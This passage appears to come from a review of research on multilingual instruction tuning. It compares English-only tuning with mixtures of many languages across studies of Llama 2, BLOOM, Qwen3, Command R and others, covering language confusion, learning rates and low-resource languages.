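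*How Many Languages Make Good Multilingual Instruction Tuning?* makes the related objection that a handful of languages may get a model to respond in many others without giving the best results on particular tasks. In its experiments with the multilingual model BLOOM and up to 52 tuning languages, transfer improved with more languages, but the best number varied with the task and the test language. Soykan and Şahin kept the total amount of training fixed and found that BLOOM-7B's average score was stable up to 13 or 14 languages, peaked there and then declined. Their best 14-language sets averaged only 56.7% over five multiple-choice-style tests, against 56.1% for the untuned model. Because tuning changed the scores so little, it is hard to distinguish the effect of three languages from that of 14 on these tests.

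Three tuning languages were not enough for low-resource languages, since performance in Hindi and Greek stayed poor. No other mixture in the study was enough either, but none of them included a low-resource language. The finding that examples in the test language add little comes from Spanish, Russian, German, Chinese and French, which are all among the languages with the most text in Llama 2's pretraining data after English. A developer who needs better Hindi therefore can't use this finding to decide whether to pay for Hindi examples.

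## The case for English data alone

Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, reported that Llama 2, tuned on English examples alone, answered French, Portuguese and Russian prompts nearly always in the language of the prompt. This worked only with enough English data and a suitable learning rate. Two months earlier, Kew and colleagues had concluded that English-centric models need a second tuning language.

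Their results are good evidence that non-English examples are not strictly necessary in these three languages, but they don't show that such examples are useless. In tests on newer models, leaving out the other languages reduces performance a little with some base models and a lot with others.

### BLOOMZ and mT0

The idea that English training carries over to other languages is older than chat assistants like these. In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022), which Shaham and colleagues cite, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues tuned two families of multilingual models, BLOOM and mT5, on P3, a collection of English tasks. The tuned models also improved in other languages that appeared in their pretraining data. On sentence completion in several languages, the largest BLOOM model's score rose by more than 50%.

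The researchers then extended P3 to 46 languages and tuned the models again. The resulting models, BLOOMZ and mT0, did better still, even on English tasks. But the extended collection also included new kinds of task, so the extra languages may not account for all of the improvement.

These tests were also easier than answering a user's question in Finnish. Most had fixed answers, and the instructions were in English even when the material was not. BLOOMZ's accuracy on XNLI fell from 53% to 40% (chance is 33%) when the instructions were translated by people into the test language. Scores on translation and summarization rose early in training and then declined. Chirkova and Nikoulina set a harder test, with open-ended requests written entirely in the test language and a base model trained mostly on English.

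### Seven tuned models

Their main model was Llama 2 13B, tuned on Dolly, a crowdsourced set of 15,000 English instructions and responses. They varied this setup in several ways:

- They replaced Dolly with the 1,000 examples of LIMA.
- They used the smaller Llama 2 7B, or TowerBase 7B, a version of it with further pretraining on ten languages.
- They replaced full tuning, which adjusts all the model's weights, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes them and trains a small set of added weights.
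- They added machine translations of Dolly into French, Portuguese and Russian.

They tuned each version at three learning rates and chose among them with automatic checks in all four languages. One program identified the language of each response, another checked the spelling, and a chat version of Llama 2 judged whether the response was relevant. A developer who follows this method can train on English data alone, but still needs some prompts in each target language, though no reference answers, to choose the learning rate.

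The main test used 113 instructions covering 25 kinds of task. GPT-3.5 rated the responses to all of them, and native or fluent speakers rated the responses to 30 in each language. Both scored each response from 0 to 2 on six criteria: helpfulness, correct language, fluency, factual accuracy, logical coherence and harmlessness. The table gives some of the human scores. "Other" is the average for French, Portuguese and Russian.

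| Base model, tuning data and method | Helpfulness, English | Helpfulness, other | Correct language, other | Factual accuracy, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, English Dolly, full | 1.77 | 1.35 | 1.87 | 1.46 |
| Llama 2 13B, LIMA, full | 1.60 | 0.94 | 1.27 | 1.16 |
| Llama 2 13B, English Dolly, LoRA | 1.70 | 1.14 | 1.87 | 1.29 |
| Llama 2 7B, English Dolly, full | 1.87 | 1.19 | 1.71 | 1.42 |
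| Llama 2 13B, translated Dolly, full | 1.79 | 1.09 | 1.96 | 1.24 |
| TowerBase 7B, English Dolly, full | 1.80 | 1.24 | 1.89 | 1.31 |
| TowerBase 7B, translated Dolly, full | 1.57 | 1.20 | 1.92 | 1.26 |

With 30 prompts per language, differences of about 0.1 could easily be due to chance. The 7B model's lead over the 13B model in English is probably an example.

### Right language, weaker facts

A response scored 2 for correct language if it was in the language of the prompt, 1 if it occasionally switched to another and 0 if it was in the wrong language. If $p$ is the share of responses in the wrong language and $q$ the share that switched, the average score is

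$$2 - 2p - q.$$

The main model averaged 1.87, so $2p + q = 0.13$ and $p$ cannot exceed 6.5%. At most six of the 90 non-English responses were in the wrong language. This is the strongest result in favour of English-only tuning, because adding a second tuning language greatly reduced wrong-language replies in Kew and colleagues' experiments.

Responses in the other languages were still less helpful than those in English, averaging 1.35 against 1.77. Chirkova and Nikoulina left out responses in the wrong language when they averaged the other five criteria, so those responses don't explain the gap. One cause was lower factual accuracy, which averaged 1.46 in the other languages against 1.80 in English. For example, the model explained the rules of sports popular in the United States well in English but often made them up in the other languages. Some advice was also too obvious to be useful.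 One Russian answer told the user to install a window blind by following the instructions that came with it.

None of the variations, including further pretraining on ten languages and the translated examples, improved factual accuracy. This suggests the English-only data was not the main reason for the errors. The model may have learned fewer facts in Russian, or may retrieve them less reliably, and a few thousand instruction examples are unlikely to change that.

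The model also handled more complicated requests. When Chirkova and Nikoulina added requirements to the instructions, such as listing a certain number of options or writing in a scientific style, it met 65% of them in Russian and 62% in English. But when asked to format the answer as a web page, it succeeded only 14% of the time in Russian, compared with 57% in English.

### Why the learning rate matters

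During tuning, the model's weights change a little at each step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t u_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the weights at step $t$, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, and $u_t$ is the change that the training program computes from the latest examples. With Adam, the method used here, the typical size of $u_t$ stays roughly constant, so a learning rate ten times as high moves the weights roughly ten times as far per step.

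With full tuning, the three rates gave three different results:

- At $10^{-6}$ the model learned too little, and its responses were less relevant in some languages.
- At $10^{-5}$ it did well on all the automatic checks in every language, unless the training data was LIMA.
- At $10^{-4}$ it overfitted to the tuning language. It replied in the wrong language more often, and more of its words failed the spelling check because it mixed languages.

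A plausible explanation is that each English example trains the model both to carry out the request and to write in English. If training changes the weights very little, the model learns neither well. If it changes them somewhat more, the model learns to carry out requests, while the language of the prompt still determines the language of the response. If it changes them too much, the model becomes so likely to write in English that it does so even when the prompt is in Russian.

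Tests in English alone could easily miss this problem. The model tuned on LIMA scored a respectable 1.60 for helpfulness in English but did badly in the other three languages.

### Why 1,000 English examples were too few

LIMA produced the worst non-English results of any version. Helpfulness fell to 0.94 and correct language to 1.27, so up to 36% of responses were in the wrong language. Russian scored lowest for helpfulness, at 0.68. GPT-3.5 gave the same model a much higher average of 1.52 for non-English helpfulness.

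LIMA's content probably did not cause the weak transfer to other languages, because Chirkova and Nikoulina got similar results when they cut Dolly down to a similar size. So 1,000 good examples may be enough to train an English assistant, as Zhou and colleagues found, but too few for the model to apply what it learned in other languages.

It is less clear whether the cause was the small number of examples or the number of times the model was trained on each one. Every run lasted 1,000 steps, so training repeated a small set many more times than a large one. A shorter run on LIMA might have done less damage, but LIMA failed at all three learning rates, so lowering the learning rate alone did not solve the problem.

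### What translated examples changed

Adding translations of Dolly raised the 13B model's correct-language score from 1.87 to 1.96, close to the maximum. But human-rated helpfulness in the other languages fell from 1.35 to 1.09. The drop is probably real, because it appeared in all three languages and GPT-3.5's ratings on the larger set of prompts also fell, from 1.72 to 1.57. With TowerBase the changes were in the same direction but too small to mean much.

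Translation errors may have made the tuned model less helpful, since its training responses were translated by NLLB-3.3B, an automatic translation model. Kew and colleagues found no such drop in helpfulness with translations by GPT-3.5, so machine translation is not always harmful. Neither study compared the two translation systems.

The result is also weak evidence about small additions. The model's training data was split equally among four languages, so about three quarters of the examples were not in English. In the well-known PaLM 2 experiment with 40 non-English examples, the share was 1%. The failure of a large amount of translated text doesn't show that a few dozen well-written examples would do harm.

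### Can both studies be right?

Kew and colleagues found English-only tuning inadequate with the same family of models. The two teams trained and scored their models quite differently:

| | Chirkova and Nikoulina | Kew and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| English-only data | 15,000 or 1,000 examples | 3,200 conversations |
| Tuning method | Full tuning or LoRA | LoRA |
| Learning rate for LoRA | $10^{-4}$ worked best | $10^{-5}$ only |
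| Length of training | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps |
| Helpfulness of replies in the wrong language | Left out of the average | Lowest grade |

The scoring rule can't explain much of the disagreement. The 13B model tuned on English Dolly gave so few responses in the wrong language that penalizing them would have changed its score only slightly.

LoRA is not a sufficient explanation either. Chirkova and Nikoulina's LoRA model was less helpful than their fully tuned one, but both scored 1.87 for replying in the correct language. Model size is also not a sufficient explanation. Chirkova and Nikoulina's 7B model mostly replied in the right language, while Kew and colleagues found that even Llama 2 70B needed a second tuning language.

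The learning rate probably doesn't explain the English responses. Kew and colleagues tried only one rate, a tenth of the best LoRA rate in the other study. But too low a rate should leave the model close to its base version, which tends to continue German text in German. That should make the responses less relevant rather than push them into English.

The most likely remaining explanation is the amount of data and the number of passes through it. At 64 sequences per step, 2,000 steps come to 128,000 sequences, or about 40 passes through 3,200 conversations if each sequence holds one. Long training on a small English set also caused the problem with LIMA. Poro fits this pattern, since it often failed to reply in Finnish after tuning on a few thousand English conversations. PaLM 2 is an exception, but it had far more multilingual pretraining than Llama 2.

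The obvious test is to tune Llama 2 with Kew and colleagues' settings on 15,000 English examples and then on 3,200 for fewer passes, but nobody has run it. Until someone does, the safest reading is that a second tuning language is necessary only under some training settings.

### English-only tuning of newer models

Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues (2025), in *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data*, used a recipe much like the successful one above, with 10,000 English examples, full tuning and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. They then added as many as 5,000 examples in each of Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. GPT-4o rated responses in eight languages, including English, on a scale from 1 to 5, and any response in the wrong language got a 1.

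| Base model | English only | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 35B | 4.26 | 4.34 |
| Aya 23 7B | 3.64 | 3.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.52 | 3.01 |

The Aya models are multilingual by design, and the larger one gained only 0.08 from the extra data. That gain may be partly luck, since it compares one English-only model with the best of seven mixtures. Llama 3.1 8B gained much more. Its rating rose from 3.13 to 3.75 in French and from 2.70 to 3.26 in Portuguese, although the mixture contained no Portuguese. These are two of the three languages in which Llama 2 had done well with English data alone, so enough English data and a moderate learning rate evidently don't guarantee good results in other languages.

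Llama 3.1 was much weaker in languages that Chirkova and Nikoulina did not test. After English-only tuning, it scored 1.44 in Arabic and 1.71 in Japanese. The best mixture raised these scores to only 1.81 and 2.41, so the model had problems beyond a lack of non-English examples.

The largest recent comparison also shows how much depends on the base model. *Multi-SFT* (Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues, 2026) built a training set of about 500,000 examples in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian. It tuned nine base models on this set and, separately, on the original English versions of the set's sources. Every run made one pass through the data at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. The table shows scores for one model from each family on MARCO, which covers five languages, and IFEval, which is in English. Both test whether responses meet explicit requirements.

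| Base model | MARCO, English-only tuning | MARCO, five-language tuning | IFEval, English-only tuning | IFEval, five-language tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 49.5 | 50.9 | 67.5 | 69.5 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 41.7 | 50.2 | 52.9 | 59.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 34.0 | 47.8 | 61.6 | 56.0 |

Five-language tuning beat English-only tuning on MARCO for all nine models. The gain was 1 to 3 points for the Qwen3 models, 3 to 9 for EuroLLM, which is built for European languages, and 9 to 14 for the English-centric OLMo 2.

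The team also replaced many of the original responses with new ones from other models, so language was not the only difference. The new responses may explain much of EuroLLM 9B's gain, since that model improved almost as much on the English test. They can't easily explain the result for OLMo 2 7B, which gained 14 points on MARCO but lost almost 6 in English. English-only tuning clearly left that model well below the multilingual performance it could reach.

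The small differences for Qwen3 are the best recent support for using English data alone. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) reports similar support from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises on problems and receives rewards for good answers. Training Qwen3-8B-Base only on English problems improved its results on difficult new tasks in all 14 languages tested, by 1.3 points on average. But Dhaliwal and colleagues found that even Qwen3 usually did better when a second language was added to the English tuning data.

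A remaining argument for English alone is that training on other languages may harm performance in English. Baiamonte and colleagues found a lower English average for seven of their nine models after five-language tuning, usually by a modest amount. But some losses in English after multilingual tuning have another cause. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, took an already post-trained Qwen3 model and tuned it further on maths solutions. One measure of its accuracy in English fell from 86.2% to 74.1% with solutions in six languages, and to 74.5% with English solutions alone. And when Shimabucoro and colleagues kept all 10,000 English examples and added examples in other languages, English ratings barely changed. A developer who can add examples rather than replace them therefore has little reason to leave out other languages for the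 sake of English.

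## The case for covering many languages

Adding examples in a low-resource language to the tuning data usually improves results in that language, even if the data already covers several others. This is the best-supported argument for wide coverage. Dhaliwal and colleagues also argue that adding languages helps those outside the tuning data. One added language does seem to help, but there is much less evidence that a fifth or a tenth improves accuracy in any language but its own.

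### 220 tuning runs

Dhaliwal and colleagues tuned five base models on 22 language mixtures for each of two tasks, maths and API calling, which makes 220 runs. They used Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma-3 models with 1 and 4 billion. The largest mixtures had ten languages.

They tested the models in English, Spanish, Japanese, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, and varied which of the first five went into mixtures of the same size. No mixture included Telugu. French, German, Russian, Chinese and Thai were used only to enlarge the mixtures. Varying the languages makes it less likely that an apparent effect of the number of languages comes from one particular language, which was a problem in the main experiments of Kew and colleagues.

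The maths test was MGSM, 250 school-level word problems that people had translated from English. For API calling, Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated an English dataset of conversations in which a model must call a tool such as a calculator. Each language has 3,174 training examples and 399 test examples, and the two sets use different tools. A call is correct only if the tool, every argument name and every value match the reference exactly.

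### The effect of one added language

The table compares models tuned on English plus one other language with models tuned on English alone. Gains are medians in percentage points. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which the two-language model was more accurate, with its 95% confidence interval.

| Test language | Gain, API calling | Gain, maths | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
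| The added language | 9.27 | 8.4 | 87.5% (73.9 to 94.5) |
| Another non-English language | 3.38 | 1.6 | 74.4% (67.1 to 80.5) |
| English | 0.88 | 3.4 | 75.0% (59.8 to 85.8) |

The win rates correspond to 35 of 40, 119 of 160 and 30 of 40 comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, because each English-only model was the baseline for four two-language models. One unlucky English-only run could therefore lose four comparisons in English at once, so the intervals are probably too narrow. This matters little for the gain in the added language, which is large. The English gain in API calling is only three or four test questions out of 399.

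Some of the gain in API calling may come from learning which parts of a call to translate. Tool and argument names stayed in English in every language, while Claude translated argument values where that seemed appropriate. Japanese examples show whether to write a Japanese user's destination in Japanese or in English. Without them, a model tuned only in English may use the wrong language, which makes the whole call wrong.

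### From two languages to ten

As the mixtures included more languages, accuracy levelled off in high-resource languages but generally kept rising in low-resource ones. This held for all four models with at least a billion parameters. The smallest model, Qwen-3 0.6B, got slightly worse at API calling after four languages in high-resource tests and after five in low-resource ones, but showed no such decline in maths. Dhaliwal and colleagues suspect that it lacked the capacity for more languages.

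The rise in the low-resource average could be due to the greater variety of larger mixtures or to their greater chance of containing Bengali and Swahili, both of which are in the ten-language mixture. To separate these effects, Dhaliwal and colleagues compared models tuned on two languages, including the test language, with models tuned on four, six or nine languages that did not include it. They focused on the largest model in each family.

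In Spanish and Japanese, the models tuned on six or nine other languages were never significantly worse, and those tuned on four others were significantly worse in one of eight comparisons. In Bengali and Swahili, even the models tuned on nine other languages were significantly worse in three of eight comparisons and significantly better in none. In English, models tuned on six or nine languages other than English matched or beat those tuned on English and one other language.

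These results are weaker than they look. A comparison on only 250 or 399 test questions can easily miss a five-point difference, so a model that is "not significantly worse" may still be worse. The nine-language models also had four and a half times as many training examples as the two-language ones. Even so, the results support including a low-resource language in the training data if a developer needs it.

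A regression over all the runs allows a rough comparison of the two effects. It accounts for the model's size and family and for the task, and also includes the terms

$$0.089\, I + 0.053\sqrt{L/10}$$

where $I$ is 1 if the test language was in the mixture and 0 otherwise, and $L$ is the number of tuning languages. If accuracy runs from 0 to 1, as the size of the coefficients suggests, including the test language is worth 8.9 points. Going from three tuning languages to ten is worth $0.053 \times (1-\sqrt{0.3}) \approx 0.024$, or 2.4 points. The confidence interval for the coefficient puts this between about 0.8 and 4 points.

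Even 2.4 points may be an overestimate. The formula cannot represent a plateau, because the square root keeps rising with $L$. Since every language contributed the same number of examples, $L$ measures the amount of training data as well as its variety.

Telugu should be the clearest test of transfer because it was always held out, but Dhaliwal and colleagues group it with other low-resource languages in their discussion and give no separate figure for it there. They conclude that gains remain limited for low-resource languages that are very different from those in the tuning data.

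### BLOOM with 1 to 52 languages

In *How Many Languages Make Good Multilingual Instruction Tuning?*, Shaoxiong Ji and Pinzhen Chen tuned the 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM 52 times. They started with English alone and added one language each time, first Chinese and then 50 others in alphabetical order. Each language had the same set of about 65,000 instructions. They tested the models on three sets of commonsense questions with fixed answers.

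On two of the three tests, average accuracy tended to rise with the number of languages, with diminishing returns, while on the third it fluctuated. Adding a test language to the mixture usually improved accuracy in that language immediately, as with Estonian, Italian and Thai.

The results for Swahili suggest that tuning on Swahili itself mattered much more than the number of tuning languages. On one test, accuracy in Swahili had a correlation of 0.56 with the number of tuning languages and 0.96 with their total family relatedness to Swahili. Ji and Chen interpret such results as evidence that related languages help. But their total includes the test language itself, and Swahili's only close relative among the 52 tuning languages is Xhosa, which they added last. The total would therefore have hardly changed until they added Swahili as the 43rd language, so the correlation of 0.96 most likely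 means that accuracy in Swahili stayed roughly flat through the first 42 languages and then jumped.

Results for languages that were never added are consistent with this. Haitian Creole and Basque were in BLOOM's pretraining data but not in the tuning data. Tuning improved accuracy in both, but adding more languages made no significant difference. Quechua was in neither dataset, and accuracy in Quechua stayed close to that of the untuned model.

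Adding a language did not always help. Accuracy in Turkish stayed about the same when the researchers added Turkish, and on one test accuracy in Russian stayed below the untuned model's even after they added Russian. Accuracy also dropped on all three tests when they added Korean, the 25th language, although the training run looked normal. They trained only one model for each number of languages, so the drop may have come from a bad run rather than from adding Korean.

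English and Chinese gained little from wide coverage. On one test, both did best after tuning on English alone.

### More languages or more training?

In both of these studies, adding languages also increased the amount of training. This is a particular concern for API calling. After Dhaliwal and colleagues set aside 150 examples for validation, 3,024 remained in each language. At 512 examples per update, six passes through the English set take only about 35 updates, compared with 71 for two languages and 354 for ten. The English-only models might have improved from longer training alone. Ji and Chen reduced the problem by using larger batches as they added languages, but the number of updates still grew about tenfold.

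In *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared training sets of equal size. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 English maths problems, then added either new English problems or translations of the first 1,000. The model could already follow instructions, so the results may not carry over fully to tuning base models. The table shows average accuracy on 500 other problems in 11 languages.

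| Training problems | English only | English and other languages |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 54.2% | |
| 2,000 | 55.8% | 57.9% (with Russian) |
| 3,000 | 57.1% | 58.4% (with Russian and French) |

Adding Russian raised accuracy by 3.6 points, while adding the same number of English problems raised it by 1.6, so a little under half of the gain could have come from more training alone. With 3,000 problems, the gains were 4.1 and 2.9 points, so more English data could account for about 70% of the gain. The multilingual sets still did better at both sizes, even though they contained fewer distinct problems. *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports that multilingual training data helped more than monolingual data, in models that answer questions about images.

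Yang and colleagues then increased the number of added languages to seven, each with the same 1,000 problems. Average accuracy outside English rose from 51.7% to 55.8% with Russian, the first language added, and to 57.8% with all seven. Russian therefore accounted for two thirds of the improvement. The remaining two points required 6,000 more training examples, so the variety of languages may have contributed little to them. Accuracy in English fell from 79.2% to 76.6%.

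Much of the apparent conflict between the newer studies and the early ones disappears because adding languages in the newer studies also lengthened the training. The early studies kept the total amount of training data fixed, and gains levelled off at three or four languages. In the newer studies, later languages may have helped held-out languages partly because of the extra training.

But extra training can't explain most of the benefit of including the test language. The two-language models in Dhaliwal and colleagues' study were trained on twice as much data as the English-only models, whichever language they were tested in. Their median gain was still larger in the added language than in other non-English languages, by about six points for API calling and about seven for maths.

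### A hundred languages on a fixed budget

In *Centurio*, Geigle, Schneider and colleagues (2025) increased the number of training languages from one to 100 while keeping the training set at 770,000 examples. They trained vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. About a fifth of the examples involved text inside images, and these were left untranslated. They kept half of the rest in English and machine-translated the other half, dividing it equally among 6, 24, 52, 69 or 99 other languages.

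They sorted the languages into five tiers by how much data exists for each language, and added those with the most data first. Tier 5 includes German and Chinese, and tier 1 includes Maori and Telugu. The table shows average scores out of 100 over 13 tasks. The number of examples per language is calculated from the size of the set.

| Added languages | Examples in each | Tier 5 | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | English |
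|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 28.5 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 30.4 | 14.4 | 53.6 |
| 6 (tier 5) | 51,000 | 34.0 | 26.7 | 26.3 | 31.0 | 16.5 | 53.7 |
| 24 (tiers 4 and 5) | 13,000 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 30.6 | 17.4 | 51.5 |
| 52 (tiers 3 to 5) | 6,000 | 34.1 | 29.0 | 32.1 | 31.4 | 17.7 | 52.7 |
| 69 (tiers 2 to 5) | 4,500 | 33.4 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 34.5 | 17.0 | 54.1 |
| 99 (some of tier 1 too) | 3,100 | 34.4 | 28.9 | 30.7 | 32.6 | 19.3 | 52.6 |

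Every tier scored at or near its best when its own languages joined the mixture, and adding more languages afterwards did little harm. The average score of the tier 5 languages hardly changed when their data fell from about 51,000 examples each to about 3,100. Tiers 2 and 3 lost up to two points after their best result, but part of that loss may be noise, because the English score fluctuated by a similar amount with no clear trend. Geigle and colleagues found the same general pattern when they repeated some of the runs with Llama 3 8B.

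This result is the strongest evidence for wide coverage, because neither more data nor longer training can explain it. A developer with a fixed budget could cover 99 languages instead of six with almost no loss of performance in the original six.

The results also help explain why the early studies found a plateau. Some of the tasks had answers such as "yes" or a letter, so the model could not lose points by replying in the wrong language. On these tasks, the average for tier 5, the high-resource languages, was 42.9 after English-only tuning and 42.7 with 99 added languages. For these languages, multilingual data apparently did little except get the model to reply in the right language, and a few tuning languages are enough for that. But the tier 3 average on the same tasks rose from 36.4 with six added languages to 40.5 once tier 3 itself was included, so the tier 3 examples taught the model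 more than which language to reply in.

For languages held out of training, wider coverage mainly helped the model reply in the right language. When Geigle and colleagues increased the number of added languages from six to 24, the share of replies in the expected language on an image-captioning task rose from 36% to 85% for tier 2 languages, although the mixture still contained none of them. The average tier 2 score over all tasks barely changed.

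Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *Building Multilingual Bridges*, where they trained a 3.35-billion-parameter model to reason in the language of the prompt. They compared training on English plus one, two or ten other languages, with at most 5,000 reasoning examples per added language. As they added languages, accuracy stayed flat on all three tests used for this comparison, including one of instruction following. But the model reasoned in the prompt's language increasingly often, even in languages for which it had no reasoning examples. Their final model, trained to reason in 45 languages, used the prompt's language more than 93% of the time on average on each of six tests, which together covered 60 languages.

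*Turning Speech Language Models into Multilingual Listeners* (2026) reports that a model that answers spoken questions did better overall when trained on 23 languages than on 10. This is weaker evidence about instruction tuning, because training mainly had to connect a speech encoder to a language model that could already answer questions.

### Does this apply to chat?

The early studies saw gains level off mainly in open-ended conversation, whereas maths problems and API calls have correct answers. Covering many languages might help with tasks of that kind but do little for a chat assistant.

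The best test of this comes from preference optimization, a later stage of training. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) started with Aya 23 8B, a model already instruction-tuned in 23 languages. They trained it on 50,000 prompts, either all in English or divided equally among five or 23 languages. They used two methods, DPO, in which the model learns from a fixed set of better and worse responses, and RLOO, in which it writes new responses during training and a second model scores them. The table shows how often an LLM judge preferred the trained model's response to the original model's, averaged over 23 languages. Ties don't count as wins, so a score below 50% can still be an improvement.

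| Training languages | RLOO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.4% | 43.3% |
| 5 | 54.4% | 43.8% |
| 23 | 54.0% | 47.0% |

With RLOO, which gave better results throughout, the gains stopped at five languages or earlier. This fits the early plateau, although the model had already learned to follow instructions in all 23 languages. With DPO, most of the gain came between five and 23 languages, but the win rate in English fell from 52.0% to 44.5%. The task also mattered, since in summarization, going from five to 23 languages raised the win rate with RLOO from 65.1% to 70.7%. The chat task alone therefore doesn't fully explain the plateau, because the training method also changes the result.

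Translation is another task in which the model has to write in the target language. *The Effect of Language Diversity When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Translation* (Stap and Monz, 2025) reports results from tuning a version of Llama 2 on translation between six languages, then 12, then 17. Going from six to 12 slightly improved translation even between the original six. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, their score was 0.880 with 12 languages, against 0.876 for a model tuned only on translation between English and the other five. Going from 12 to 17 lowered the score for the original six by 0.003 and raised the score for the six languages added in the previous step by 0.01. The amount of training also grew with each step, so even these small gains may not have come from the added languages.

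More languages can also make a small model slightly worse. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on maths problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Average accuracy was 51.0% with ten languages and 48.7% with 15. Accuracy in Telugu fell from 12.8% to 9.6%, even though Telugu was one of the five added languages. The drop is eight questions out of 250 and may be chance, but accuracy clearly stayed low with Telugu included. Three different sets of five languages gave 47.6%, 44.0% and 15.6%, so with only five languages the result depended heavily on which ones were used.

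The early and later studies mostly agree on high-resource languages, where Kew et al. and Dhaliwal et al. both found that scores levelled off. The largest gains in the later studies came from adding languages such as Bengali and Swahili to the tuning data, which Kew et al. did not try.

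## What the few non-English examples teach

A few non-English examples can raise a model's scores by getting it to answer in the user's language or by improving its answers in that language. In English-centric models, much of the gain comes from answering in the right language. PaLM 2 already did that after tuning on a single language, but its scores still rose with 40 non-English examples, so the quality of its answers probably improved.

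### Measuring language confusion

Language confusion occurs when a model answers wholly or partly in a language the user did not want. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, built a test for it with prompts in 15 languages. In the monolingual part, the user writes in Turkish, for example, and expects a Turkish reply. In the cross-lingual part, the user writes in English and asks for a reply in Turkish.

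Their main measure is the line-level pass rate (LPR), the share of responses in which every line is in the right language:

$$\mathrm{LPR} = \frac{|R \setminus E_L|}{|R|}$$

$R$ is the set of all responses and $E_L$ the set of responses with at least one line in the wrong language. Suppose a model answers three of five German prompts entirely in German, one in English, and one in German with a closing line in English. The last two responses are in $E_L$, so the LPR is 3/5, or 60%. Reply-language agreement would probably be 80%, because the last response is mostly in German.

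A language-identification program checks each line longer than four words. A separate word-level pass rate gives the share of the remaining responses that contain no stray foreign words. Neither check measures whether the response answers the question, so a base model that continues a Korean question with more Korean questions gets a perfect score.

### Command R with and without other languages

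Marchisio and colleagues at Cohere tuned two versions of the base 35-billion-parameter Command R model. They tuned one only on English instruction data. For the other, they added examples in other languages, mostly machine translations, to make up 10% of the mixture. The table shows the line-level pass rates.

| Version of Command R | Prompt in the reply language | English prompt asking for another language |
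|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.2% | 1.1% |
| Tuned on English only | 77.8% | 78.3% |
| Tuned on 90% English, 10% other languages | 98.3% | 78.2% |

Tuning on English alone made the model worse at replying in the user's language, and tuning on the mixture almost eliminated the problem. The mixture also contained more data, but extra training alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, because training on English had the opposite effect. The result does not show that a few dozen examples would have been enough, because 10% of a large training set can be thousands of examples.

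The last column shows how often the model wrote in the language that an English prompt asked for. The base model almost never did, mainly because it did not follow the instruction. Even putting the prompt into a question-and-answer template raised the score to 20.9%. English tuning taught the model to follow such requests, and adding other languages did not raise the score further. Marchisio and colleagues suggest that this task depends on understanding an English instruction such as "Reply in French". If the added examples had simply made Command R more inclined to write in French or Korean, this score should have risen too. They seem to have taught it the narrower habit of answering in the language of the prompt.

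With a few non-English examples in the tuning data, whole lines of English nearly disappeared from replies, but stray English words became slightly more common. For prompts in the reply language, the word-level pass rate was 98.7% for the base model, 96.2% after English tuning and 95.5% after tuning on the mixture.

### Llama models that switched to English

Marchisio and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of released models. The table gives average line-level pass rates for prompts in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese.

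| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.7% | 12.1% |
| Command R | 85.9% | 99.6% |
| Command R+ | 78.4% | 99.2% |

The Llama 2 base model nearly always continued a Korean prompt in Korean, but the tuned version never produced a response fully in Korean. Tuning probably taught the model to answer in English, since it can't have erased the model's knowledge of Korean so completely.

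The problem is worst in these six languages. Over all 15 languages, the tuned Llama 2 averaged 48.3%, with 95.7% in Spanish and 59.0% in German. The comparison is less controlled than the Command R experiment, because the tuned Llama models differ from their base versions in everything Meta did after pretraining. Marchisio and colleagues infer that English-centred tuning caused the drop. Their Command R experiment supports this, but English tuning lowered Command R's score by only about eight points. Llama 2 may have been more vulnerable because its pretraining text was mostly English, or Meta's tuning may have been longer and more intensive. Meta evidently fixed the problem soon afterwards, since Llama 3.1 70B scored 99.0% over the same 15 languages.

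### Better answers from PaLM 2

PaLM 2 had far fewer wrong-language responses to fix. Shaham and colleagues checked 240 responses by hand, 20 for each of the 12 test languages, all from models tuned on a single other language. Only one was in the wrong language. The 40 non-English examples still raised the scores.

The result of 239 out of 240 is weaker evidence than it looks. The responses came from 12 different models, so only about 20 can have come from the English-only model, which the 40 examples improved. With a sample that small, that model could have answered in the wrong language 10% of the time without anyone noticing.

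Correcting the reply language would probably not have raised the scores much. Shaham and colleagues asked their LLM judge only which of two answers was better and did not mention language. Such judges often overlook that a reply is in the wrong language, and Shaham and colleagues did not penalize this separately, as Kew and colleagues did. A rise in the PaLM 2 scores is therefore more likely to reflect better answers.

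Shaham and colleagues did not investigate what made the answers better. After English-only tuning, PaLM 2 may have behaved like a helpful assistant less reliably in Czech than in English, and the 40 examples may have taught it to behave the same way in every language. The judge's preference could also reflect tone or length more than substance.

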